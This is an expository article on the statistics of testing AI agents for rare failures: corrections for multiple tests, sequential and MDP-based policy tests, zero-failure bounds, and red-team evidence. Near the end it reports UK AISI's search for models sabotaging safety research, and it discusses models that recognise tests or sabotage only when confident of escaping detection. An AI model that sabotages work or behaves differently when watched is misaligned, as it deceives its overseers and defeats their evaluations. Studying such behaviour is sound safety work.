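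The chance of at least one false fail grows with the number of categories tested. With 630 runs in each of ten categories and at most two failures allowed per category, an agent with a 0.1% failure rate in every category has about a 23% chance of failing at least one test. To bring this below 5%, the tester could use about 910 runs per category and allow four failures, which raises the total from 6,300 runs to 9,100.

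A developer that makes a separate claim about each category needs stricter tests to keep the chance of any false claim at or below 5%. Suppose it publishes a statement for each category in which the agent passes, and customers rely on the statement for the tasks they care about. If the agent is over the limit in all ten categories, and each independent test has a 5% chance of wrongly passing it, the chance of at least one false statement is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. The Bonferroni correction divides the accepted error by the number of claims, so each test is allowed a 0.5% error. A fixed test then takes about 1,100 runs per category instead of 630. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi derive this correction and a related one by Simes for testing several dangerous capabilities at once. A laboratory should use one of these corrections if it makes a claim about each capability, but not if its only claim is that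 the model passed every test.

*Multi-Objective Good Arm Identification with Bandit Feedback* (Jiang, Hatano and Takimoto, 2025) studies how to decide whether any of several candidates meets all of M thresholds. Every run gives a score for each threshold, so a developer could check the same runs for unauthorised edits, false reports and leaked data. If at least one candidate meets all the thresholds, the main term in the number of runs depends only on the margin by which the best candidate meets them. To show that none does, the algorithm has to test every candidate.

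The number of samples their guarantee requires grows with the logarithm of M, because they correct every confidence limit for the number of thresholds. A false-pass guarantee doesn't need this correction, because a candidate that breaks one threshold can pass only through a mistake about that threshold. They do need to correct for the number of candidates, because each additional unsafe candidate is another chance of a false pass.

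### Testing again after a fail

A developer whose agent fails will usually change the prompt and test again. If the change doesn't help, the new version still has a 5% chance of a false pass. After ten unsafe versions, the chance that at least one has passed is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The developer releases the version that passed, and someone who hears only about that test will overestimate the evidence that it is safe. Testing the same version ten times has the same effect if the developer discards the earlier results.

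If the agent has not changed, the remedy is to keep all the runs. An anytime-valid test can continue from the capital it had reached, so a bad start counts against the agent, but later runs can still make up for it. The test of a new version has to start from a capital of 1, because the old runs came from a different policy.

To allow for up to ten versions, the authority can reduce the accepted false-pass probability to 0.5% for each. The total chance of a false pass is then at most 5%, even if the developer uses the result of one test to design the next version. For an agent at 0.1%, the lower limit on the average number of runs rises from 390 to about 720 if the accepted chance of a false fail stays at 5%. In the betting test, the capital has to reach 200 instead of 20, which takes about 790 runs instead of 445. If nobody knows how many versions there will be, the authority can accept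 a false-pass probability of 2.5% for the first version and halve it for each later one. In the betting test, an agent at 0.1% then needs ln(2)/0.0067, or about 100, more runs for each version than for the one before.

These corrections work only if the authority knows about every attempt. A developer who tests ten versions privately and submits the one that did best has had ten chances to get a good result by luck, but the authority sees only one. The authority could require developers to register each test before it starts, or it could ignore the private results and test the submitted version on fresh runs. If that version is unsafe, a single fresh test at the 5% significance level would pass it at most 5% of the time, however many versions the developer had tried first. If the authority lets the developer submit another version after every fail, it also has to correct for the number of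 tests it runs itself.

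## What changes when the system acts over many steps?

A coding agent may take hundreds of steps in one run, and a judge who records only whether the run failed discards most of that information. A tester could instead record every step: the situation, what the agent did, and the situation that followed. The policy test that Ariu and colleagues developed for Markov decision processes (MDPs) uses these individual transitions as its samples.

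In this setting, the tester knows the policy, the reward for each action in each state and the probability of starting in each state, but not the transition probabilities. The value of the policy is its average total reward, discounted by a factor γ per step. The tester has a generative model and decides in advance what share of the samples to take from each state-action pair.

### An agent with three states

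Ariu and colleagues illustrate the problem with an example that has three states and one action. The states can stand for a coding agent that is outside its authorised scope (state 1), inside its scope with permission to edit files (state 2), or inside its scope with read-only access (state 3). The agent is equally likely to start in any of the three states, and the discount factor γ is 0.9.

Suppose each step inside the scope earns 1 point, each step outside earns nothing, and the agent passes if its value is above 8.8 out of a possible 10. At most 12% of its steps may then be outside the scope, with later steps counting less. Subtracting 0.88 from every reward moves the threshold to zero and gives the paper's rewards of −0.88 in state 1 and 0.12 in the other two states.

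The table compares the true transition probabilities with two alternatives, A and B. In all three cases, an agent in state 3 stays there.

| Transition model | From 1 to 2 | From 1 to 3 | From 2 to 1 | Stays in 2 | Steps outside the scope | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 75% | 25% | 50% | 50% | 13.5% | Fail |
| A | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 3.3% | Pass |
| B | 50% | 50% | 100% | 0% | 10.6% | Pass |

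### The cheapest way to reverse the verdict

The tester has to rule out every transition model under which the agent would pass. As with a single failure rate, the number of samples depends on the alternative that is hardest to distinguish from the truth. If p is the true model, q an alternative and ω(s,a) the share of samples taken from action a in state s, the average evidence per transition against q is the sum of ω(s,a) × KL(p,q) over all pairs, where each KL divergence compares the two models' next-state probabilities for that pair. The characteristic time T* is therefore given by

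1/T* = min_q Σ_(s,a) ω(s,a) KL_(s,a)(p, q),

where the minimum is over all models q that reverse the verdict. A test that keeps to these shares needs at least T* × kl(δ, 1 − δ) transitions on average. Ariu and colleagues state the bound in the limit as δ approaches zero, with ln(1/δ) in place of kl(δ, 1 − δ).

A single transition from state 1 to state 3 rules out model A, and a single step that stays in state 2 rules out model B. The hardest alternative to rule out is much closer to the truth. It lowers the chance of moving from state 1 to state 2 from 75% to about 68%, and the chance of moving from state 2 to state 1 from 50% to about 47%. Together, these changes bring the agent down to exactly 12%. If the tester samples the three states equally, each transition gives about 0.0042 of evidence against this model, so any test with δ = 5% needs at least about 640 transitions on average.

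### Why the search is difficult

For a single failure rate, the alternative that is hardest to rule out is the threshold itself. In a Markov decision process (MDP), the tester has to search many combinations of transition probabilities to find the hardest alternative. The set of models that reverse the verdict may also not be convex, meaning that a mixture of two models in the set can fall outside it. For example, an agent can pass under models A and B but fail under the true model, which is exactly halfway between them.

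This happens because the probabilities of successive steps multiply. Under A, an agent that leaves state 1 never returns. Under B, it returns half the time and otherwise ends up in state 3. In the halfway model, it moves from state 1 to state 2 with 75% probability and always returns eventually from there, so its chance of returning is 75%, higher than under either A or B. When a set is not convex, a search that improves the model by small steps may stop at an alternative that is harder than those nearby but not the hardest in the set. The tester would then overestimate the evidence and could stop testing too soon.

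### Exchanging the goal and the constraint

Ariu and colleagues avoid this difficulty by not searching for the closest model that reverses the verdict. They fix how far a model may be from the estimated one and look for the worst value within that distance. The worst value is the lowest one if the system passes under the estimated model, and the highest one if it fails. If the worst value is on the same side of the threshold as the estimate, every model that reverses the verdict must be further away than that distance.

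The set of models within a given KL distance is convex. The value is not a convex function of the transition probabilities, but unless a model already has the worst possible value, some small change to it makes the value worse. Allowing a slightly greater distance therefore always gives a slightly worse value. This is why the two questions have matching answers, which is not generally true of non-convex problems.

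To find the worst model, Ariu and colleagues construct a "reversed MDP". In the original MDP, the agent chooses an action and the environment determines the next state. In the reversed MDP, a state is a pair (s,a) from the original, and an "action" is the choice of the next state s′. The known policy π then supplies the next action a′. A policy in the reversed MDP is thus a complete set of transition probabilities for the original, and its value equals that of π under those probabilities.

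This turns the search for the worst model into policy optimisation, a familiar problem in reinforcement learning. A gradient method calculates how a small change to each transition probability would affect the value, then changes all of them in the direction that makes the value worse. If the resulting model is too far from the estimate, the method replaces it with the nearest model within the permitted distance. Repeating these steps leads to the worst model.

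### The test step by step

The full procedure is called PTST, for Policy Testing with Static Sampling:

1. Observe one transition from the state-action pair that is furthest behind its planned share.
2. Update the estimated transition probabilities.
3. Divide the stopping threshold β by the number of transitions so far, t. This gives the permitted distance.
4. Find the worst value within that distance.
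5. If it is on the same side of the limit as the estimated value, stop and give that verdict. Otherwise go back to the first step.

The stopping threshold is

β = ln(1/δ) + (S − 1) Σ_(s,a) ln(e[1 + N(s,a)/(S − 1)]),

where S is the number of states and N(s,a) is the number of transitions observed from each pair. With probability at least 1 − δ, the total evidence that separates the estimated model from the true one stays below β for the whole test. The tester can therefore check after every transition without raising the chance of a wrong verdict above δ.

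Ariu and colleagues prove that the average number of transitions divided by ln(1/δ) approaches T* as δ approaches zero. No other test with the same sampling shares can achieve a lower ratio in that limit.

The same approach could be used for policy evaluation. To report a value to within ε, the tester would need to rule out every model whose value differs from the estimate by more than ε in either direction, whereas a pass or fail verdict requires ruling out only the models on the other side of the limit. For small differences in value, the evidence per transition grows roughly with the square of the difference, so an estimate accurate to half the gap between the value and the limit takes about four times as many transitions as a verdict. Policy identification is harder because the tester would need to find the worst difference between two values, and Ariu and colleagues note that the standard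 gradient method may not find it.

### Optimal for a tiny error probability

The second term of β accounts for errors in the estimated transition probabilities. It grows only with the logarithm of the sample size, so it becomes negligible compared with ln(1/δ) when δ is small enough. At δ = 5%, however, ln(1/δ) is only about 3, so the second term can still matter.

The effect is large even in small examples. The table gives the lower limit and the point at which PTST should stop if the estimated probabilities are close to the true ones. It covers the three-state agent and the smallest system in Ariu and colleagues' experiments, which has two states and two actions. Both use equal sampling.

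| System | δ | Lower limit (transitions) | PTST should stop after about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three states, one action | 5% | 640 | 13,300 |
| Three states, one action | 10⁻¹⁵ | 8,300 | 21,600 |
| Two states, two actions | 5% | 83 | 900 |
| Two states, two actions | 10⁻¹⁵ | 1,080 | 1,990 |

At δ = 5%, PTST needs roughly 21 times as many samples as the lower limit for the three-state agent and 11 times as many for the smaller system. It would come within twice the limit for the three-state agent only if δ fell to about 3 × 10⁻²⁵, a level of certainty that no release decision requires.

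With five states, five actions and 100 samples from each state-action pair, the second term is 4 × 25 × (1 + ln 26), or about 426. PTST can stop after these 2,500 transitions only if they provide an average of at least 0.17 units of evidence each. If transitions did provide that much evidence, the lower limit at δ = 5% would be about 15 transitions, fewer than the 25 state-action pairs. With 1,000 states and ten actions, 100 samples per pair make a million transitions, and the second term is about 11 million. Each transition would have to provide an average of about 11 units of evidence, about 2,600 times as much as in the three-state example.

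A lower threshold might reduce the number of samples needed. The current one allows for errors in every transition probability, including those that hardly affect the value, although the tester only needs to know whether the value is above or below the limit. Garivier and Kaufmann's simulations showed that track-and-stop was similarly too conservative. But until someone proves that a lower threshold is safe, a tester who needs the guarantee has to use the current one.

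The lower limit also depends on the sampling shares. In the system with two states and two actions, it is 83 transitions with equal shares and about 54 with the best fixed shares. The best shares depend on the transition probabilities, which the tester doesn't know in advance.

### What the experiments measured

Ariu and colleagues tested PTST on three artificial systems with two, three and five states, each with as many actions as states. They set γ to 0.9, sampled all pairs equally, varied δ from 10⁻² to 10⁻¹⁵ and averaged the results over 30 instances. PTST stopped earlier than the comparison method at every δ in all three systems.

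The comparison method, KLB-TS, comes from *Adaptive Sampling for Best Policy Identification in Markov Decision Processes* and was designed to find the best policy. To use it for testing, Ariu and colleagues gave it two candidates: the policy under test and another with a value of zero. Its stopping rule didn't use the fact that the second value was zero, so it solved a harder problem than PTST. KLB-TS also replaced the difficult search with a simpler, more cautious bound. The experiments don't show how much of the saving came from the better search and how much from knowing the threshold.

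Ariu and colleagues give no exact figure for the saving, because they present the stopping times only as curves. They report in the appendix that the advantage tended to grow with the number of states and actions. Computing time also grew, mainly because of the step that brings each model back within the permitted distance. In the smallest system, PTST should stop after about 960 transitions at δ = 10⁻² and 1,990 at δ = 10⁻¹⁵. Reducing the error probability by a factor of ten trillion only about doubles the sample, which again shows that at ordinary values of δ most of the samples are needed to cover the second term of β.

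The experiments also replaced the solver from the proof with an approximate method that takes at most 20 gradient steps per check. For the smallest system, the proven convergence rate would require more than 100 billion steps to guarantee an error below 0.01. That rate is a worst-case bound, and 20 steps may often be enough. But a search that stops early can miss the worst model, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is and can lead to a premature verdict. The proven limit on wrong verdicts therefore doesn't apply to the shorter stopping times.

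Another difficulty is that the proof divides the permitted distance among the state-action pairs, runs the gradient method for that division, and repeats this for a grid of possible divisions. With 25 pairs and only three levels for each, the grid could contain up to 3²⁵, or about 850 billion, divisions. Ariu and colleagues describe their algorithm as computationally tractable, but for more than a few pairs that seems to require a better way to search the divisions.

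### What the guarantee assumes

PTST's limit on wrong verdicts and its optimality depend on the following conditions:

- There is a finite number of states and actions.
- The next state depends only on the current state and action, and the transition probabilities never change.
- The tester knows the reward for every state-action pair, and rewards are not random.
- The tester knows the starting distribution, and every state has some chance of being the starting one.
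- The tester knows the policy's action probabilities, and the policy sometimes takes each action in each state.
- A generative model lets the tester sample any state-action pair at any time.
- The tester fixes the sampling shares in advance, and every pair gets a positive share.
- The value is not exactly on the threshold, and the rewards alone don't settle the verdict, so some transition models would lead to a pass and others to a fail.

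A coding agent built on a language model violates several of these conditions. Some are also hard to meet for ordinary machines, since few testers can put a physical robot into any state they like.

Wang and Ariu's *Adaptive Joint Testing of Policies in Discounted Markov Decision Processes* removes the need for a generative model and for fixed shares. Their algorithm follows a single trajectory, learns where to spend its time, and decides for each of several policies whether its value is positive or negative. But the system must meet an ergodicity condition, roughly that a reference policy keeps returning to every state. The three-state agent breaks this condition because it never leaves state 3. An agent that can delete a repository it can't recover would also break the condition, unless the tester could restore the repository. The optimality guarantee still holds only as δ approaches zero,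 so it doesn't show that the method is efficient at δ = 5%.

### Whole runs or single transitions

A tester who scores whole runs doesn't need to know the states, rewards or transition probabilities, but each sample takes an entire run.

For the three-state agent, a discount factor of 0.9 is equivalent to ending each run with 10% probability after every step. The share of steps outside the scope is then the chance that a run ends there. A judge can check the last state of each run and compare the rate of runs that end outside the scope, 13.5%, with the limit of 12%. For δ = 5%, this takes at least about 2,460 runs on average. Runs average nine transitions, so the total is about 22,000 transitions, compared with 13,300 for PTST. The lower limit is 640, so a better stopping rule may be able to save far more.

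But PTST loses this advantage as the system grows. With 1,000 states and ten actions, it would take about 21 billion transitions, even if each transition still gave 0.0042 of evidence against the hardest alternative. Scoring whole runs would still take about 2,460 runs if the failure rate and the limit stayed the same, which would be about 22,000 transitions if the runs didn't get longer.

Starting the agent in a chosen state is most useful when a dangerous situation is rare but the tester can reproduce it. Suppose an agent gets permission to delete branches in 1% of its tasks and wrongly deletes one in 2% of those tasks, so its failure rate is 0.02%. If the limit is 0.1% and δ is 5%, testing whole runs would take at least 5,500 runs on average. A tester who already knows the 1% figure can start the agent with the permission in place and check only that it wrongly deletes a branch less than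 10% of the time, which takes at least about 52 samples.

If the tester doesn't know how often the agent gets the permission, she can split the 0.1% limit between the two steps. She might check that the agent gets the permission in less than 2% of tasks and deletes wrongly in less than 5% of the cases where it has the permission, since 2% × 5% is 0.1%. She needs at least about 850 runs for the first check and 220 samples for the second, which together are still about a fifth of the whole-run total. As with the ten task categories, each check can use δ = 5%, because an agent over the 0.1% limit must exceed at least one of the two figures. This method doesn't require a model of every state, but she must know that there is no other route to a wrong deletion, and a reproduced situation must resemble the real one closely enough that the agent behaves the same way.

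### Monitoring a policy with logged runs

Sometimes the tester has no simulator and can't run the new policy, so she has only a growing log of runs from the old one. She may want to check each day whether the log has enough data to judge how well the new policy would do. Ordinary confidence intervals, like fixed-sample tests, lose their guarantees if she checks them repeatedly.

A confidence sequence solves this problem. *Anytime-valid Optimal Policy Identification* (2026) defines it as a series of intervals, one for each sample size, for which the probability that every interval contains the true value is at least 1 − δ. A tester can pass the policy as soon as an entire interval lies on the safe side of the limit, and the chance of a false pass is at most δ no matter when she stops. *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits* (2022) gives such sequences for problems with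 one step per decision. The old policy may change as data come in, but the coverage condition must hold throughout.

Stephan Bongers, a researcher at CWI, the Dutch national institute for mathematics and computer science, has extended confidence sequences to decisions over many steps. His example uses records of a small grid game that a friend plays every day to estimate whether a different strategy would do better. If the intervals for the two strategies overlap at first, one might collect more games and check again. In Bongers's simulation, the ordinary interval missed the true value at several sample sizes. Over many repetitions, the chance that the confidence sequence had missed the true value at any point so far stayed within the accepted error.

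A tester who plans for several looks can keep all her data, for example by checking twice with a 2.5% error probability each time. Bongers writes that, after an inconclusive ordinary interval, any further conclusion has to rest on a new, independent set of games, which is too strict in this case. A confidence sequence is more useful when nobody knows how many looks there will be, but it is wider than an ordinary interval from the same data. With a common formula for asymptotic sequences, a 95% sequence is at least about 1.55 times as wide, so it takes about 2.4 times as many runs to reach the same width.

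Confidence sequences don't remove the curse of horizon, so a log of long runs may still contain little information about the new policy. Bongers's sequences are also asymptotic, so their guarantee is approximate and relies on large samples. He presents them as an alternative to exact sequences, whose assumptions are often too restrictive for general reinforcement learning. Relying on large samples is a serious weakness when failures are rare, because a log of thousands of runs may contain only two or three failures. Bongers lists the paper with the full derivation as work in progress. A grid game is also a much easier case than an agent that fails once in a thousand long runs.

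## How many clean runs show that a failure is rare?

Many safety tests end without a failure. A clean record shows that failures are not very common, but even a long one doesn't prove that the failure rate is zero.

If the coding agent fails with probability p0 on each run, independently of the others, it completes n runs without a failure with probability (1 − p0)ⁿ. An agent with a higher failure rate is even less likely to do so. A tester who passes only agents with n clean runs will therefore pass an agent at or over the limit with probability at most (1 − p0)ⁿ. Setting this equal to δ and solving for n gives

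n = ln δ / ln(1 − p0).

For a small p0, ln(1 − p0) is close to −p0, and ln 0.05 is close to −3, so at δ = 5% the test needs about 3/p0 clean runs. This means n clean runs give a 95% upper limit of about 3/n on the failure rate, which statisticians call the rule of three. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) credits Hanley and Lippman-Hand with the classic discussion of the problem in 1983.

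| Limit | Clean runs needed at δ = 5% | Time for one agent at two hours per run |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 25 days |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 8 months |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 7 years |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 68 years |
| 1 in a million | 2,995,731 | 680 years |

Reducing δ to 1% makes each of these counts only about half as large again.

The rule limits how often unsafe agents pass, but not how often safe agents fail. An agent with half the permitted failure rate completes the required runs without a failure only about 22% of the time (the square root of 5%), whatever the permitted rate is, so the test wrongly fails about 78% of such agents. To pass 95% of the time, an agent needs a failure rate about 58 times lower than the permitted one. The test also fails 26% of agents with a tenth of the permitted rate, but allowing two failures in 628 runs, instead of none in 299, reduces that to about 3%.

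The tester has to choose between these tests in advance. *CORE-RL* (2026), which certifies policies trained by reinforcement learning, uses the zero-failure rule to show that 45 clean episodes are enough for a 5% limit on the failure rate at 90% confidence. It also suggests adding episodes only while certification still looks achievable from the early results. This can save runs, but recalculating an ordinary Clopper–Pearson limit at each stage raises the chance of a false pass.

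### From a rate to a number of failures

If users give the agent 100 million tasks, a limit of one failure in 100,000 tasks allows 1,000 failures. An authority could instead first choose F, the average number of failures it would tolerate over M tasks. The limit is then F/M, and the zero-failure rule requires about 3M/F clean runs.

To allow 1,000 failures in 100 million uses, the developer needs about 300,000 clean runs. To allow ten, it needs 30 million. If even one failure would be too many, it needs more than 300 million, over three times the number of times users will ever run the agent. A thousand deleted branches may be tolerable if the users have backups. For a failure that must never happen, clean test runs alone can't provide enough evidence before release.

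### Aircraft, cars and layers of protection

Engineers faced this problem long before language models. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli considered flight software that may fail at most once in a billion hours. By the rule of three, showing this takes three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years for one computer. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show they were no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

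One common reply is that a dangerous system has several layers of protection, but their failure rates can be multiplied only if the layers fail independently. Suppose a wrong deletion by the coding agent does harm only if a monitoring program and a human reviewer both miss it. Testers check each of the three layers on 1,000 tasks and find no failures, so each layer's failure rate has an upper limit of about 0.3%. Multiplying the three limits would put harm at less than once in 37 million tasks, but a confusing repository could mislead all three layers at once. Butler and Finelli argued that experiments can't justify assuming independence at such low failure rates.

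*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) cites a 2020 bound that doesn't assume the layers fail independently. Harm requires every layer to fail, so if the system fails with probability p, each layer must fail with probability at least p. The chance of 3,000 clean tests across the three layers is then at most (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which puts an upper limit of 3/3,000, or 0.1%, on the system's failure rate. This limit comes from adding the layers' test counts, because multiplying their separate failure limits would require independence.

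### Kaur's limit on what a clean sheet can prove

How far should a clean sheet (a test without failures) change a tester's mind? Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compares two hypotheses. Under one, the system's failure rate is an unacceptable p. Under the other, it is an acceptable rp, where r is a fraction such as one half. After n clean runs, the odds of the unacceptable rate are multiplied by

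Λ₀ = [(1 − p)/(1 − rp)]ⁿ.

AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If p is 1% and the acceptable rate is 0.5%, seeing no failures on all 520 multiplies the odds that the true rate is 1% rather than 0.5% by 0.07. A tester who initially thought the two rates equally likely would then put the probability of the 1% rate at about 7%. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the factor is 0.77, and the probability of the higher rate falls only from 50% to about 44%.

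Kaur calls the largest change in the odds that one result can produce, within a given testing budget, the evidential ceiling. For evidence of safety, a clean sheet sets the ceiling, and relabelling or averaging the same results can't raise it. Let τ be the factor to which the odds must fall, and N the largest number of runs the tester can afford. The lowest p at which a clean sheet can meet this standard is

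p_min ≈ ln(1/τ) / (N(1 − r)).

With a budget of 100,000 prompts and r = 0.5, p_min is about 1.4 in 100,000 even if the tester only wants to halve the odds. Below that rate, no benchmark within the budget is large enough, and Kaur recommends relying on other kinds of evidence. A stricter judge can sometimes help by counting borderline answers as failures, since they are more common than serious failures. But the test then measures the rate of borderline answers, and the developer needs a reason to think that serious failures decline with that rate.

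Kaur derives τ from how bad each of the two errors is. If releasing an unsafe system is a hundred times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and both hypotheses start out equally likely, the odds that the system is unsafe have to fall to 1/100. Reaching those odds takes 915 clean prompts for p = 1% and 92,097 for p = 0.01%.

These formulas follow from the binomial probabilities, and Kaur doesn't claim they are mathematically new. They show how much evidence a test with no failures would provide, but not how likely an acceptable system is to produce that result. With r = 0.5, that probability is about τ. In the test with 915 prompts, a system with an acceptable failure rate of 0.5% will finish without a failure only about 1% of the time. To have a good chance of passing, the developer of an acceptable system needs either a longer test that allows some failures or a system that fails much less often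 than the acceptable rate.

Kaur also compares a clean sheet with a single failure. One failure in n runs multiplies the odds by (1/r)[(1 − p)/(1 − rp)]ⁿ⁻¹. With 520 prompts and rates of 0.01% and 0.005%, one failure nearly doubles the odds of the worse rate, while a clean sheet reduces them by less than 3%. The two results are equally strong evidence when p is

ln(1/r) / (2n(1 − r)),

or about 0.13% for 520 prompts. At higher rates the clean sheet is stronger, and at 1% Kaur puts it at 1.4 times the evidence of one failure, measured on a logarithmic scale.

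That comparison is easy to misread, because at 1% both results, no failures and one failure, favour the safer hypothesis. In 520 runs, a system with a failure rate of 1% would fail about five times, and one with a rate of 0.5% would fail between two and three times, so a single failure fits the lower rate better. Kaur notes that one failure counts against the system only when p is below twice the crossing rate, or about 0.27% here. So p must be between 0.13% and 0.27% for a single failure to count against the system but carry less weight than a result with no failures.

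All these figures assume that the runs are approximately independent, but benchmark prompts often share templates. Suppose the 520 prompts come in groups of 25, with a correlation of 0.1 between results in the same group. Under the beta-binomial model, which Kaur recommends for such data, a system with a 1% failure rate would have about an 8% chance of passing all 520 prompts, instead of 0.5%.

### Why attack success is the wrong measure

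Red teams deliberately try to make a system misbehave, and each of their campaigns can provide far more evidence than a prompt from a fixed list. In one of Kaur's hypothetical examples, a skilled team succeeds in 90% of its campaigns against unsafe systems and 10% of those against acceptable ones. A single unsuccessful campaign then reduces the odds that the system is unsafe by a factor of nine. If unsafe systems failed 0.1% of the prompts in a fixed benchmark and acceptable ones failed 0.05%, the same reduction would take about 4,400 prompts without a failure.

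The strength of the evidence depends on how much more often the team succeeds against unsafe systems than against acceptable ones. If the team succeeds against 90% of unsafe systems and 85% of acceptable ones, an unsuccessful campaign reduces the odds that the system is unsafe by only a third. If the team succeeds equally often against both, an unsuccessful campaign provides no evidence. Readers can't tell these cases apart if a developer reports only the attack success rate.

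To measure how often it succeeds against unsafe systems, the team needs a positive control, which is a model known to have the dangerous ability. Kaur says that laboratories routinely build such models but rarely report how often their tests detect the ability. A whole campaign counts as one trial, even if it contains a hundred prompts, because the attackers choose each prompt based on the previous answers.

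An unsuccessful attack campaign is evidence that skilled attackers can't easily make the system do harm. It doesn't show how often the coding agent exceeds its authority when nobody is attacking it, so it can't replace the 299 clean runs.

### How much prior evidence can save

Kaur's odds formula also shows how much evidence collected before the test can reduce the number of clean runs needed. Suppose the agent's failure rate is either one in 100,000, which is unacceptable, or one in a million. If both are equally likely at first, it takes about 327,000 clean runs to reduce the probability of the worse rate to 5%. Unlike δ, this is a probability about the particular agent. If earlier evidence had already reduced that probability to 10%, about 83,000 clean runs would be enough to reach 5%.

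That saving is useful, but the test is still very large. To use only 327 runs, the tester would have to be 94.99% sure of the better rate before testing. Prior evidence can replace most of the runs only if it is almost strong enough to justify the decision on its own.

The result also depends on the exact prior. With a uniform prior for the failure rate, n clean runs leave only about an even chance that the next n will be clean too. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini made this point about failure-free operating time in 1993, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. With the Jeffreys prior, the chance is about 71%.

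An assessor can seldom justify one exact prior. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) therefore considers a collection of possible Bayesian analyses and finds the lowest probability of future failure-free operation that any of them gives. This prevents a developer from choosing the most favourable prior, but someone still has to decide which analyses belong in the collection.

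For a release test, someone other than the developer should also check the evidence behind the prior. That evidence has to apply to the agent being tested. A predecessor's clean record is weak support, because a new model can be worse in some respects, as GPT-6.2 Astra was.

### What published zeros establish

Kaur compared the sizes of eight evaluation suites with these requirements. The suites range from 250 to 2,100 items. Seven have at least the 299 items needed for a run with no failures to support an upper limit of 1% on the failure rate, but none has the 2,995 needed for 0.1%. A run with no failures gives an upper limit of 0.57% on AdvBench and 0.14% on the largest suite.

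Comparing two models is harder. If one fails on 1% of prompts and the other on 0.5%, an 80% chance of detecting the difference requires about 3,700 prompts per model. In Kaur's simulations, the detection rate ranged from 15% to 59% across the eight suites. These figures depend only on the number of items and the assumed failure rates, so they don't rank the suites by quality. The suites also measure different things. XSTest, the smallest, counts refusals of harmless requests, and SafetyBench, the largest, consists of multiple-choice questions.

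Bukkapatnam and Karuturi study the claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability, so a success by the model is the bad outcome. They use a one-sided test to decide whether k successes in n independent attempts are few enough to conclude that the true success rate is below p0. In an exact binomial test, the tester calculates the probability that a model with a success rate of p0 would succeed k times or fewer, and accepts the claim if that probability is at most δ. With k = 0, this is the zero-failure rule.

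They argue that evaluators readily produce evidence that a model can do something, but rarely produce rigorous evidence that it can't do it at a rate that matters for policy. They found some widely cited evaluations too small for the thresholds that the accompanying policy claims implied. Stating the threshold in advance leaves less room for dispute about whether the test was large enough.

The saving of up to 40% that they report for Wald's sequential test doesn't apply when every run is clean. In the earlier example, the test needs 326 clean runs to pass an agent, compared with 299 under the zero-failure rule.

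A reported failure rate of 0% may not mean that there were no failures. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined zero or near-zero results from several developers and found that a reported 0% can lack a denominator or a rounding rule. It could then mean no failures in 50 runs, or four in 1,000 rounded down. The counts that were available measured different things. An OpenAI result came from repeated runs of a single task. Anthropic counted challenges that its model had 30 attempts to solve, while in Google's Gemini report the model had between five and 30 attempts, depending on the challenge. A tester can't simply put any of these numbers into the zero-failure formula as independent runs. The audit covered one selected result per developer, so it doesn't show how common these practices are. Kaur's preliminary review of nine documents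 from leading developers found only one result with exact numbers of both failures and trials.

### AISI's search for research sabotage

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, shows how hard it can be to turn "no failures" into a rate. The researchers tested whether AI models would sabotage safety research. They placed Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 in simulated jobs as research assistants at an AI company. Each task, such as creating training data or choosing monitors for another model, gave the assistant opportunities to do the work badly on purpose. A second AI model played the user and made up the results of the assistant's commands.

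The researchers found no confirmed sabotage by any of the four models. But they don't report how many runs they did, so readers can't calculate what failure rate this result rules out. If a model had completed 100 independent runs without sabotage, the 95% upper limit on its sabotage rate would be about 3%. With 1,000 such runs, the limit would be about 0.3%.

Even with a total, it would be unclear what to count as a run. The model playing the user could return to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else, often because the assistant had refused or had recognised the test. One scenario could therefore contain several branches with the same beginning. Counting each branch as an independent run would overstate the evidence. If the tester counted only the last branch, the results would omit any sabotage in the abandoned ones.

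Refusals also make some clean runs less informative. Sonnet 4.5 and the early version of Opus 4.5 often refused to help with the research. A model that openly refuses a task hasn't sabotaged it, but the run shows little about what it would have done had it accepted. If half of 600 runs ended in refusal, only 300 would test whether the model sabotages work that it agrees to do.

The count of zero also depends on how well the judges detect sabotage. A language model flagged a small share of the conversations as sabotage. Human reviewers examined a subset of the flagged cases and concluded that all of them were false alarms. This supports the finding of no confirmed sabotage, but it doesn't show how much real sabotage the automated judge would miss. Souly and colleagues found the judge difficult to tune because they had no confirmed cases. If a judge detects only a fraction s of failures, n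 runs with no detected failures give an upper limit on the failure rate of about 3/(ns). With 299 runs and a judge that misses half the failures, the limit is about 2% instead of 1%.

The researchers fairly describe their results as initial evidence against a tendency to sabotage, since they tested a limited set of scenarios. UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* adds that a sophisticated model might attempt sabotage only when it is confident of success. If the tests never create a situation where the model has that confidence, more runs of the same tests won't reveal the behaviour.

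### When the test may miss the danger

Experts can disagree about what a clean result shows because they disagree about the test's sensitivity, which is the probability that it detects a problem that exists. When METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, its main disagreement with Anthropic was about the sensitivity of the alignment assessment (METR, 2026).

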